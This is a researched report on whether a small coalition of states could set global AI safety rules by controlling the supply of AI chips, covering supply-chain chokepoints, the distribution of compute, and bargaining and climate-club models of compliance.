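# Can a Few Countries Set Global Rules for AI by Controlling Computing Power?

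## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence who builds artificial intelligence and under what rules. "Compute" is the processing capacity that specialised chips supply for training and running AI systems. Companies train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, on tens of thousands of these chips. A handful of firms, mostly in the United States, East Asia and the Netherlands, carry out steps in the chip supply chain that nobody else can yet perform. Governments already decide who may buy the chips through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Some researchers and officials think a small group of states (the coalition) could go further by supplying chips only to countries that adopt certain safety rules, and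 so set those rules for the world without first negotiating a treaty with everyone.

### The problem with national rules

A country's safety laws apply only within its borders, but the harms they address often cross them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone using AI to design biological agents in one country and releasing them in another. A country with strict laws is therefore still exposed to what laxer countries allow. It may also lose capital and talent, because other governments can loosen their laws to attract them, as *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns. How much this matters depends on the risk. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that if France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, Americans bear the loss. But when a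 technology could shift the military balance, one state's lax rules endanger the others, and each state that holds back has to worry that its rivals will not.

The usual remedy is a treaty, but treaties on powerful technologies have become rare. According to Emery‑Xu and colleagues, the Conference on Disarmament and its predecessors produced a major arms control agreement every few years for decades, then none for more than a quarter of a century. Governments' AI rules also differ in form and in what they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that South Korea has one general statute, Britain and Australia spread their rules over many lesser instruments, and Chile and Nigeria each have a single proposal and nothing in force. Only the European Union and South Korea define the systems they cover by a property of the model itself.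 The think tank Chatham House judges that the United States, one of the two largest AI powers, has no incentive to bind its own industry by international agreement, and that China, the other, cannot accept inspections that open confidential models to outsiders.

### Why chips, of all the inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms (the methods by which a system learns) and compute. Skilled people combine these inputs, energy powers the work, and capital pays for it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a production function, the economist's description of how inputs turn into an output, and infers that whoever controls an input no one else can supply controls the output that requires it.

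An input can give its supplier leverage even if it is cheap. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a one per cent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Chips contain only tiny amounts of the metal gallium, so its θ is close to zero and even a steep price rise adds little to the cost of a chip. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at all. This leverage comes from refusing supply, so a firm or country with a very small share of the industry's revenue can have it.

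Most of the other inputs to AI would be hard for a few countries to withhold. Sastry and colleagues point out that once someone has downloaded a paper describing an algorithm, they can copy and share it at almost no cost, even if the original host takes it down. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Data and finished models spread in the same way. The trained parameters, or weights, of the leading openly published models come to about a terabyte, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), and so fit on an ordinary hard drive. People can't be copied this way, but free societies limit how far a government may control where they work and what they think about. Electricity is scarce in many places, and a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, but no small group of countries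 controls the world's supply.

A chip is a physical object with a finite capacity, and while one user occupies it another cannot. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable:

- **Detectable.** Frontier training needs large data centres that draw a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Amazon had announced by early 2024, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. An owner could hide one underground, though, and a satellite picture of a building does not reveal what the machines inside are computing.
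- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse a customer or simply unplug it.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** Few firms perform the hardest steps, and newcomers need a long time to join them. The machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest patterns on chips, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

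The same paper rates the other inputs and the resulting trained model on this scale. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is fairly clear.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
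| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row shows why proposals focus on training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Countries that control computing power therefore lose most of their leverage once the model has been trained.

### How the idea took shape

Akimitsu traces the idea behind the argument to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its trading partners' dependence into political power. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated it, arguing that states with jurisdiction over the central nodes of a global network can watch what flows through it or cut others off from it. They called the second power the chokepoint effect. In 2018 Tim Hwang was among the first to draw attention to computing power as a means of governing AI. In 2023 Trager and colleagues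 proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each state's oversight of AI meets common standards. Export controls on specialised chips would be an optional way to put pressure on countries without a certificate. They suggested that a small group of states might have to start.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues give the political reason for thinking that a small group of countries could set global rules for AI. They study non-proliferation regimes, in which states that have a technology keep it or its inputs from others. Such regimes, they note, often don't need the consent of some of the states they affect. Supplier states in the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports without waiting for buyers to agree, and the United States imposed its chip restrictions alone. Monitoring goods as they cross borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country.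 Powerful states like these regimes because the restrictions preserve their technological advantage.

O'Keefe's essay of July 2024 combined this with a programme of safety regulation. Under its proposal, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The ability to deny chips to non-compliers "undergirds the whole agreement". Later proposals keep this mechanism but change the membership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow sales of chips and chipmaking equipment only to the treaty's parties. O'Keefe put the United States and its democratic allies at the core. Barnett thinks a regime could plausibly rest instead on an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its own allies, though he doubts that leaders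 would accept the necessary inspections today.

### The argument, premise by premise

Export restrictions without consent get the coalition only part of the way. It can withhold chips from a country that objects, but it cannot pass that country's laws. The full argument works as a fork. An excluded state, one that the coalition denies chips because it rejects the rules, either changes its mind and adopts them or goes without the means to build frontier AI. In neither case does it build frontier AI outside the rules. For the fork to close, five things must be true together:

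1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute.
2. A few states control the supply of that compute.
3. Excluded states cannot soon obtain the chips, make them, or do without them.
4. The controlling states act together.
5. They use their control to spread safety rules, and they obey those rules themselves.

*If the first premise fails*, the coalition still controls chips but no longer controls AI. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in a little over four years; at the high rate, it would do so in under fourteen months. Whether this defeats the argument depends on whether the danger comes from having the most capable systems or from reaching some fixed level of capability. Heim, Anderljung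 and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, describe this as the difference between relative and absolute capability. Efficiency gains also help those with the most chips, so the best systems may remain limited to a few actors. But if a fixed level of capability is enough to do great harm, a growing number of actors will reach it. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took about a hundredth of the computation of a model like GPT-4.

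*If the second premise fails*, another supplier fills the order and the coalition merely loses a sale. The premise requires at least one chokepoint, a step that one or very few suppliers control and that others cannot soon replace. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, but a share of value doesn't show whether they control such a step. A coalition that controls a single chokepoint can block production of the finished chip, and so can an outsider that controls a different one.

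The third premise concerns a state's outside option, meaning what it can achieve in AI without the coalition's chips or consent. A government will refuse chips with rules attached if this option looks better. It can improve the option by smuggling chips, renting them remotely in someone else's data centre, building its own industry, or making do with weaker hardware or a model that somebody else trained and released. O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeds in building its own industry, his scheme "would be seriously weakened" unless China joined. Secret factories are the smallest concern at present because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They become a greater concern if regulators have to lower their thresholds to catch smaller systems, since simpler factories then become relevant.

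This premise depends heavily on the word "soon." AI chips last only a few years, so a state that loses access to them feels the loss quickly. Chipmaking equipment can produce new chips for many years, which is why the 2025 draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales among its parties but not for equipment sales.

*The fourth premise* is necessary even when one step in the chain is irreplaceable, because the holder's refusal to supply keeps finished chips from the excluded state only if firms further along the chain cooperate. Many of those firms are in other countries, and they want to sell. Firms in the leading state do too, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that leaning too far toward control would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that major powers tend to overlook their friends' violations. If the coalition splits on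 whom to exclude or what the rules should be, the excluded state can turn to the most accommodating member.

*If the fifth fails*, the coalition may succeed in every other respect without making anyone safer. It would hold most of the world's compute, so a dangerous system would be most likely to appear in its own laboratories. The argument from non-proliferation is weakest here, because strong states accept such regimes when the restrictions fall on others, and this plan requires them to restrict themselves too. Emery‑Xu and his co-authors found no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. O'Keefe, who favours the plan, admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions. Barnett traces this pressure to the risk that a state that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals, so lasting restraint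 requires verification, in which other parties check that each state keeps the rules it has accepted.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the chances were independent, all five would hold about one time in three. In practice, the chances are linked. A harsh embargo, for example, may strengthen the second premise today but weaken the third later, by giving the excluded state a reason to build its own factories. Each premise can also be partly true. A coalition that could delay an unregulated project by three years would have something valuable, though much less than the power to set global rules.

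### Three aims that share one tool

Governments can restrict chips for different purposes, and success at one is poor evidence that they can achieve another. According to an article in Lawfare, governments already use compute to influence the pace of AI and which countries stay at the frontier, and could also use it to enforce regulation. One way to tell these aims apart is to ask what a buyer would have to do to get the chips.

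If countries restrict computing power to hold back a rival, no safety law the rival could pass would win it access. Heim and colleagues describe the US controls on China as an attempt to hamper Chinese developers' ability to build frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore treats the controls as a de facto constraint on compute access between the two countries, although they are not based on any agreement.

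If the aim is to keep a lead in compute, other countries can buy chips, but only up to a limit. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States keep developing data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes it in compute. The limit would apply even to a buyer with an excellent safety record.

Compliance earns access only when the aim is to set rules. Export law already does something similar on a small scale. Since 2007, the United States' Validated End User programme has let approved buyers in designated countries, at first China, receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they accept monitoring and keep their promises about use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the programme as a precedent. Its conditions govern how a company handles particular goods. For the argument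 to work, a government would have to accept conditions on how it regulates a whole industry, which is a far larger demand.

The aims can also conflict. Emery‑Xu and colleagues stress that credible assurances matter as much as credible threats, because a state has to believe that it will get the chips if it complies. If it expects to be denied them whatever it does, it has a strong incentive to invest in its outside option and no reason to adopt the rules. Evidence that export controls slowed a rival therefore bears on the second and third premises, but does little to show whether any government would change its AI laws to buy chips.

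## Which countries control the inputs to AI chips?

Getting a frontier AI chip from design to data centre depends on firms in at least six places: the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. But only some of the steps they carry out are chokepoints.

### From design to data centre

Engineers describe what a processor should do, and specialised software turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can print. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) notes that every advanced chip depends on software from three companies. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is based in the US but German-owned. The software has to match the process of the factory making the chip, so a new supplier would need the factories' cooperation as well as good programmers.

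Nvidia, an American firm with no chip factories of its own, designs most AI processors. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts its share of the market at over 80 per cent, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power to its chips. The second figure is probably lower because Google and Amazon design processors largely for their own data centres, and these chips add to computing power but hardly appear in sales figures. Rich customers can evidently design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's processors doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they had the same total performance as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But Google is American too, so its success doesn't reduce American control over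 chip design.

The designs then go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Its share of foundry revenue rose from 65 per cent in mid-2024 to 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, and Samsung is a distant second. Intel and Samsung are possible substitutes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had products of the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre, on the market before TSMC did. But those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor. AI processors are much larger, so the same density of defects ruins a larger share of them. Samsung still has to raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work, to win major orders.

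TSMC in turn depends on other firms' machines and materials. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Japanese firms also lead in several materials. An anonymous web page, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, puts Japan's share at about 55 per cent for silicon wafers and 70 per cent for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Those figures are rough, but Japan's lead is well known. The Japanese seasoning maker Ajinomoto produces the insulating film that sits beneath most high-end processors.

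The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it to feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States had a combined market share of 100 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lapedus in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. By the second quarter of 2026, the two Korean firms held 83 per cent (SamMobile, 2026). An entrant can grow quickly once it has a working process. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of ordinary memory from 4 to 10 per cent in a year. But CXMT dates from 2016, so reaching that share took about a decade, and high-bandwidth memory also requires the skill of stacking the chips.

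Next, a packaging plant joins processor and memory on a shared base. Almost all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers. This trade is now so large that Taiwan has overtaken mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States, according to *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (Thailand Business News, 2026). Server assembly is the easiest step to move because it depends more on ordinary factories and trained workers than on secret processes.

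The waiting times in the table are rough judgements based on how long earlier entrants took. They assume that the newcomer is rich, has related experience and can buy whatever tools it needs. A country under embargo could not buy all of those tools and would probably take longer.

| Step | Leading firms | Latest share | A newcomer's wait, and the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned, US-based) | Over 85% together, May 2026 (Kundojjala and colleagues) | 5–10 years; tools must match each factory's process |
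| Processor design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US) | Nvidia over 80% of the market, early 2026 (MUFG) | 3–5 years; developers' software must also work on the new chip |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss optics (Germany) | ASML is the sole commercial maker | 10 years or more; several unique technologies must work together |
| Other equipment and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, JSR (Japan) | Japan about 55% of wafers and 70% of photoresists, undated (*AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*) | 5–10 years; extreme purity and long trials in customers' factories |
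| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% of foundry revenue, third quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | 5 years or more; high yield comes only with practice |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, second quarter of 2026 (SamMobile) | 3–5 years for an existing memory maker; stacking multiplies defects |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | Nearly all in Taiwan, 2026 (何) | 2–4 years; precise alignment on a large scale |
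| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Taiwanese firms lead | 1–2 years; mostly a matter of factories and staff |

A new chipmaker can take years to reach mass production. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, planned on about five, even with government money, a manufacturing process licensed from IBM and permission to buy any machine it wants.

### Why EUV machines are so hard to copy

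A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The previous generation of machines uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

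The light is hard to make, and most of it never reaches the wafer. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a laser hits each droplet twice, once to flatten it and once to turn it into a plasma that glows in extreme ultraviolet. The light then reflects off ten mirrors. Each is coated with dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light that hits it, so about 3 per cent remains after the tenth. Because the losses compound, a copy of the machine whose mirrors each reflected 60 per cent would deliver only about 0.6 per cent of the light, roughly a fifth as much, and would print wafers far too slowly to pay for itself.

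Anyone copying ASML's EUV machines has to reproduce several specialised industries. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser, and ASML's own subsidiary in San Diego develops the light source. Even with stolen drawings, a copier would lack the instruments that check the mirrors and the experience of the people who polish them. ASML delivered its first full prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines in mass production until about 2019. Nikon and Canon, which had once led the lithography business, never brought an EUV machine to market. Anyone starting today knows that the design works, which should help them avoid some dead ends. Factories can also make fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times. Chinese chipmakers do this, but it takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

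### Who could stop the supply?

No country leads at every step. The United States comes closest, but it makes no complete EUV machines and relies on Taiwan for most fabrication and packaging. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the wider AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers and finds that American and Chinese firms both take part in most or all of the layers, although firms can take part in a layer without being close to irreplaceable in it.

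The smallest group of countries that could stop AI chip production can be found by listing, for each step, the countries whose firms could do the work. If every country on one of these lists refuses, no chips can be made, so the shortest list is the smallest such group.

Only the Netherlands makes EUV machines, so it could cut off the supply of new ones. Germany could do the same by withholding the mirrors they need. But machines already in factories would keep printing chips for years if they got parts and repairs, so a Dutch or German refusal would at first limit growth in chip production rather than reduce current output.

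Taiwan could act much faster. If TSMC stopped work, the supply of new leading AI processors would nearly stop within months, and Samsung and Intel would need years to replace it. The United States could also act alone, by forbidding its firms to sell AI processors. The main alternative would then be China's Huawei, which will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States can also restrict what the foundries sell, because under a foreign direct product rule its export controls apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology.

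South Korea falls somewhat short of a veto, because refusing to supply high-bandwidth memory would remove 83 per cent of the supply but leave Micron's share. Together with the United States, it could cut off essentially all of the supply at once, without needing Taiwan's help or having to wait for machines to wear out. Japan could probably stop production by withholding photoresist, which factories cannot store for years, but this is less certain because the figures for its market share are rough.

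One or two countries can stop the production of frontier chips, but a coalition that wants to set rules must also be able to offer chips to the countries that comply. Producing them in anything like today's quantities requires the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. They do not all have to join the coalition, but each must be willing to keep supplying it, and any of them could use this to bargain with the others. China also has leverage through the minerals it refines.

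These lists simplify by assigning each firm to the country where it has its headquarters. Liu and Turobov count both headquarters and places of production, and the two can differ widely. Swiss firms are linked to nine elements of the supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms are linked to one element, while four have production in Vietnam. Neither a headquarters nor a production site by itself gives a government control. In the chip industry, TSMC runs a factory in Arizona, Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, and the light source in ASML's machines comes from California. Production on their territory therefore gives the US government leverage over ASML, a Dutch company, and the Taiwanese government leverage over Micron, an American one.

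The current chip shortage also reduces the revenue suppliers lose by refusing a buyer, because they can sell the same chips to another. TSMC's most advanced established production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). If supply caught up with demand, a supplier would lose a sale each time it refused a buyer.

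### Where the chips are now

The best recent estimate of where AI computing power is installed comes from Epoch AI, which combines customs records with figures for domestic production. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reportedly reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. By number of chips, China's share would be about 18 per cent, but its chips are weaker on average.

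For an older estimate, researchers listed individual clusters of AI chips from public sources and added up their performance. On this measure, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China at 15 per cent. MUFG, drawing on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, gives the European Union less than 5 per cent. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Customs records can capture chips in data centres that nobody has announced, but they can miss chips that smugglers declare as something else. Both methods are likely to undercount China. Still, the American share is probably about three-quarters, since two such different methods both put it near that figure.

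Counting data centres instead of chips can give quite a different picture. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, surveyed the 187 regions in which six large cloud companies rented out computers in October 2023. Only 30 countries had any region with AI-capable graphics processors. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. The survey did not count the chips in each region and left out Google's own processors, so it is a better guide to which countries host AI compute than to how much they have.

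A government can enforce rules most easily on machines within its borders. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction in July 2026, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed compute. China had three of them. The 12 million figure and the 27 per cent share imply a world total of roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, most of it in smaller sites that are harder to find.

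### New chips and old ones

The countries in the supply chain decide who gets new chips, but they have much less control over chips that have already been exported. Once a chip is in a foreign data centre, the host country's law applies to it, and its maker usually has no way to switch it off. American policymakers now often hope only to know where exported chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes their growing interest in location verification, meaning methods that help regulators determine where a chip is. A regulator that finds a chip in the wrong country still has to get it back or persuade someone there to unplug it.

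Rapid growth in computing power makes this gap less serious than it sounds. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 minus 1/2.5). Within about a year, a coalition that controlled only new production would therefore have decided where most of the world's computing power went.

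If a country with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute gets no more chips while the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two. It can still run everything it could run before, until its chips wear out. An embargo on new chips therefore works well against a country that needs to keep up with the frontier, but badly against one that already has enough compute for a dangerous project.

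By contrast, a government can order a data centre inside the coalition's own territory to cut off a foreign customer who rents its chips over the internet, and the order takes effect at once. The United States already has a good deal of this control, because nearly three-quarters of recent compute is located there.

### Energy, people, data and money

Energy is the input that the United States, the leading chip power, finds hardest to supply. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that permits and regulation limit how fast the country can power new data centres, while some non-democratic states have spare energy, capital and looser rules. The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and expects to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under an agreement with Washington. Chip supply would limit this campus more than energy would.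 A large H100 cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so 5 gigawatts would run four million H100s. Even if newer chips drew twice as much power and every imported chip went to the campus, filling it would take four years. Energy helps a country attract data centres, but it is a weak means of coercion because most countries can generate more at home.

Skilled people matter at every stage, and sometimes more than hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used amounts of data and compute similar to what others already had. A later issue of MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing an analysis by *The Economist*, names China and the United States as the leaders in top AI research. China therefore has plenty of its own talent, which a Western coalition could not withhold. The coalition can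 recruit people through visas and salaries, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave. CNAS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched an OpenAI reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI released it, and that many suspect know-how from OpenAI helped.

Data offers even less leverage. Much of it is on the open internet, and Sastry and colleagues observe that labelling work, a business worth about $5 billion in 2023, went largely to developing countries with lower wages. Companies and governments can refuse to share private collections, such as health records, which may hold back a specialised system. For general systems, careful data selection can make up for a good deal. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits pruning, removing duplicates and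 choosing data well. Governments nevertheless give data much more attention than its leverage justifies. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents for references to 137 elements of the supply chain. Four elements drew a third of all references, and two of those four were related to data. A third of the elements were never mentioned.

Capital is the strongest of these levers because frontier AI has become so expensive. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and most countries couldn't compete at that scale even with unrestricted access to chips. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous web page that credits Stanford's AI Index. Those figures exclude state money, and China has put close to $100 billion into its national chip fund alone. Gulf governments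 can pay from oil and gas revenue. Unlike EUV machines, which only ASML makes, capital has many suppliers. A coalition could bar its own investors from a country, which would hurt a poor country, but a rich one could tax, borrow or draw on savings.

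## How could control of chips make other states follow rules?

To influence other countries' laws, a coalition has to make chip sales conditional on what the buyer does. It first sets a standard, such as requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It then checks whether each state enforces the standard, supplies chips to those that do, and cuts off the others until they comply.

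The threat of being cut off from chips can last because buyers regularly need new ones. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the best AI chips go out of date too quickly to be worth stockpiling. Governments could also use control of chips at home, by letting a company assemble a very large cluster only if it obeys national rules.

### When would a state accept?

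Suppose that access to the coalition's chips is worth V to a state, that obeying the rules costs it C, and that its outside option is worth O. The state does at least as well by joining as by staying out if

V − C ≥ O

Suppose, using invented figures, that access to the coalition's chips is worth 100 to a state, following the rules takes away 30, and the state's best alternative to joining is worth 40. Joining leaves it with 70, so it joins. But if building its own chip industry or finding a reliable smuggler raised the value of that alternative to 75, the state would refuse, even though the coalition's offer was the same.

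For a rival of the coalition, joining also carries security risks. Foreign inspectors might learn its military secrets, and if it came to depend on the coalition's chips, the coalition could stop supplying them during a crisis. If the rival counts these risks as a loss of 35, joining is worth 100 − 30 − 35 = 35, and it refuses even when its outside option is only 40. A friendly country in otherwise the same position would accept.

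The condition also limits how strict the rules can be. With an outside option of 40, the friendly country would accept compliance costs of up to 60, but the rival would accept no more than 25. If both had an outside option of 75, the friendly country would accept costs of up to 25, and the rival would refuse even if the rules cost it nothing. A coalition that wants stricter rules must therefore either improve its offer, such as with money or the use of finished models, or make refusal less attractive by catching smugglers and restricting chipmaking equipment. With a rival, less intrusive checks may achieve more than either approach.

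A state that joins may still cheat by taking the chips while its companies ignore the rules. In the first example, a cheat gets 100 if it escapes notice and 40 if the coalition catches it and cuts it off, while an honest member gets 70. A state gains nothing by cheating once the chance of getting caught reaches one half, because 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 is also 70. In general, the chance of detection has to be at least C divided by (V − O). The less a state gains by joining, the more closely the coalition has to inspect it. If the outside option rises to 65, the state still joins, since 70 is more than 65, but the coalition now has to catch about 86 per cent of cheats (30/35).

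The buyer also has to trust the coalition. If the coalition changes its laws and the chips never come, the buyer has given up 30 to comply and has only its outside option of 40, a net result of 10. With V at 100 and O at 40, the buyer should comply only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the coalition will keep its word. This threshold is the same fraction as for detection, which supports the point by Emery‑Xu and colleagues that assurances matter as much as threats.

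### Lessons from climate clubs

Economists have studied a very similar bargain in much more detail for climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) begins with free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In the paper's simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten equal countries would each choose a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the efficient one. Safety rules for AI have the same weakness where the harm would cross borders, because a country that restrains its own laboratories also protects other countries at its own expense.

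Voluntary agreements hardly help. In Nordhaus's model of climate agreements, if countries are identical and can leave freely, only groups of two or three are stable. Each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the whole group, which moves it further from the price each member would choose alone. Once the group grows beyond that size, a country does better by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing.

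Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated it for 15 regions, with four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. In one example, the carbon price is $25 and all rich countries except the United States have joined. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and collect its own on imports from non-members.

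Across the simulations, no region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in all or nearly all of them. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, and with middling tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club aimed for $50. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target price while the penalty for staying out does not, so at some point most countries prefer to pay the penalty.

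For AI, this suggests that the content of the rules matters as much as how tightly a coalition controls chips. Most countries might accept a requirement to run safety tests, but perhaps very few would agree to stop training powerful models. Demanding that they stop could therefore leave the world with weaker rules than a modest standard would have.

Countries also differ in how readily they join. Canada took part in 88 per cent of the simulations with a tariff, China in 63 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. These differences depend mainly on how much each country trades and how much carbon its economy emits. By the same logic, the first to accept rules in exchange for chips would be countries that import many chips and have few AI developers to regulate. Countries with strong developers, whose laws matter most, would find the rules more burdensome.

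As a test, Nordhaus started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no penalties for staying out, and the coalition collapsed in every run. That fits what happened, but it is fairly weak confirmation of the model because free-riding is built into it. He also assumes that governments maximise national income, though he concedes that history is full of "wooden-headed actions" by countries and their leaders.

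Chips differ from tariffs in several ways, and most of them make the coalition's task harder:

- A small tariff can enrich the country that imposes it, so members are glad to apply the penalty. An embargo costs the seller a sale, except in a shortage like the present one. Nordhaus himself contrasts his tariffs with European sanctions on Russian energy, which hurt European consumers too.
- The model rules out retaliation, on the assumption that governments would amend trade law to forbid it. A coalition that withholds chips has no such protection.
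- The model contains no security cost of the kind that made the rival refuse in the example above.
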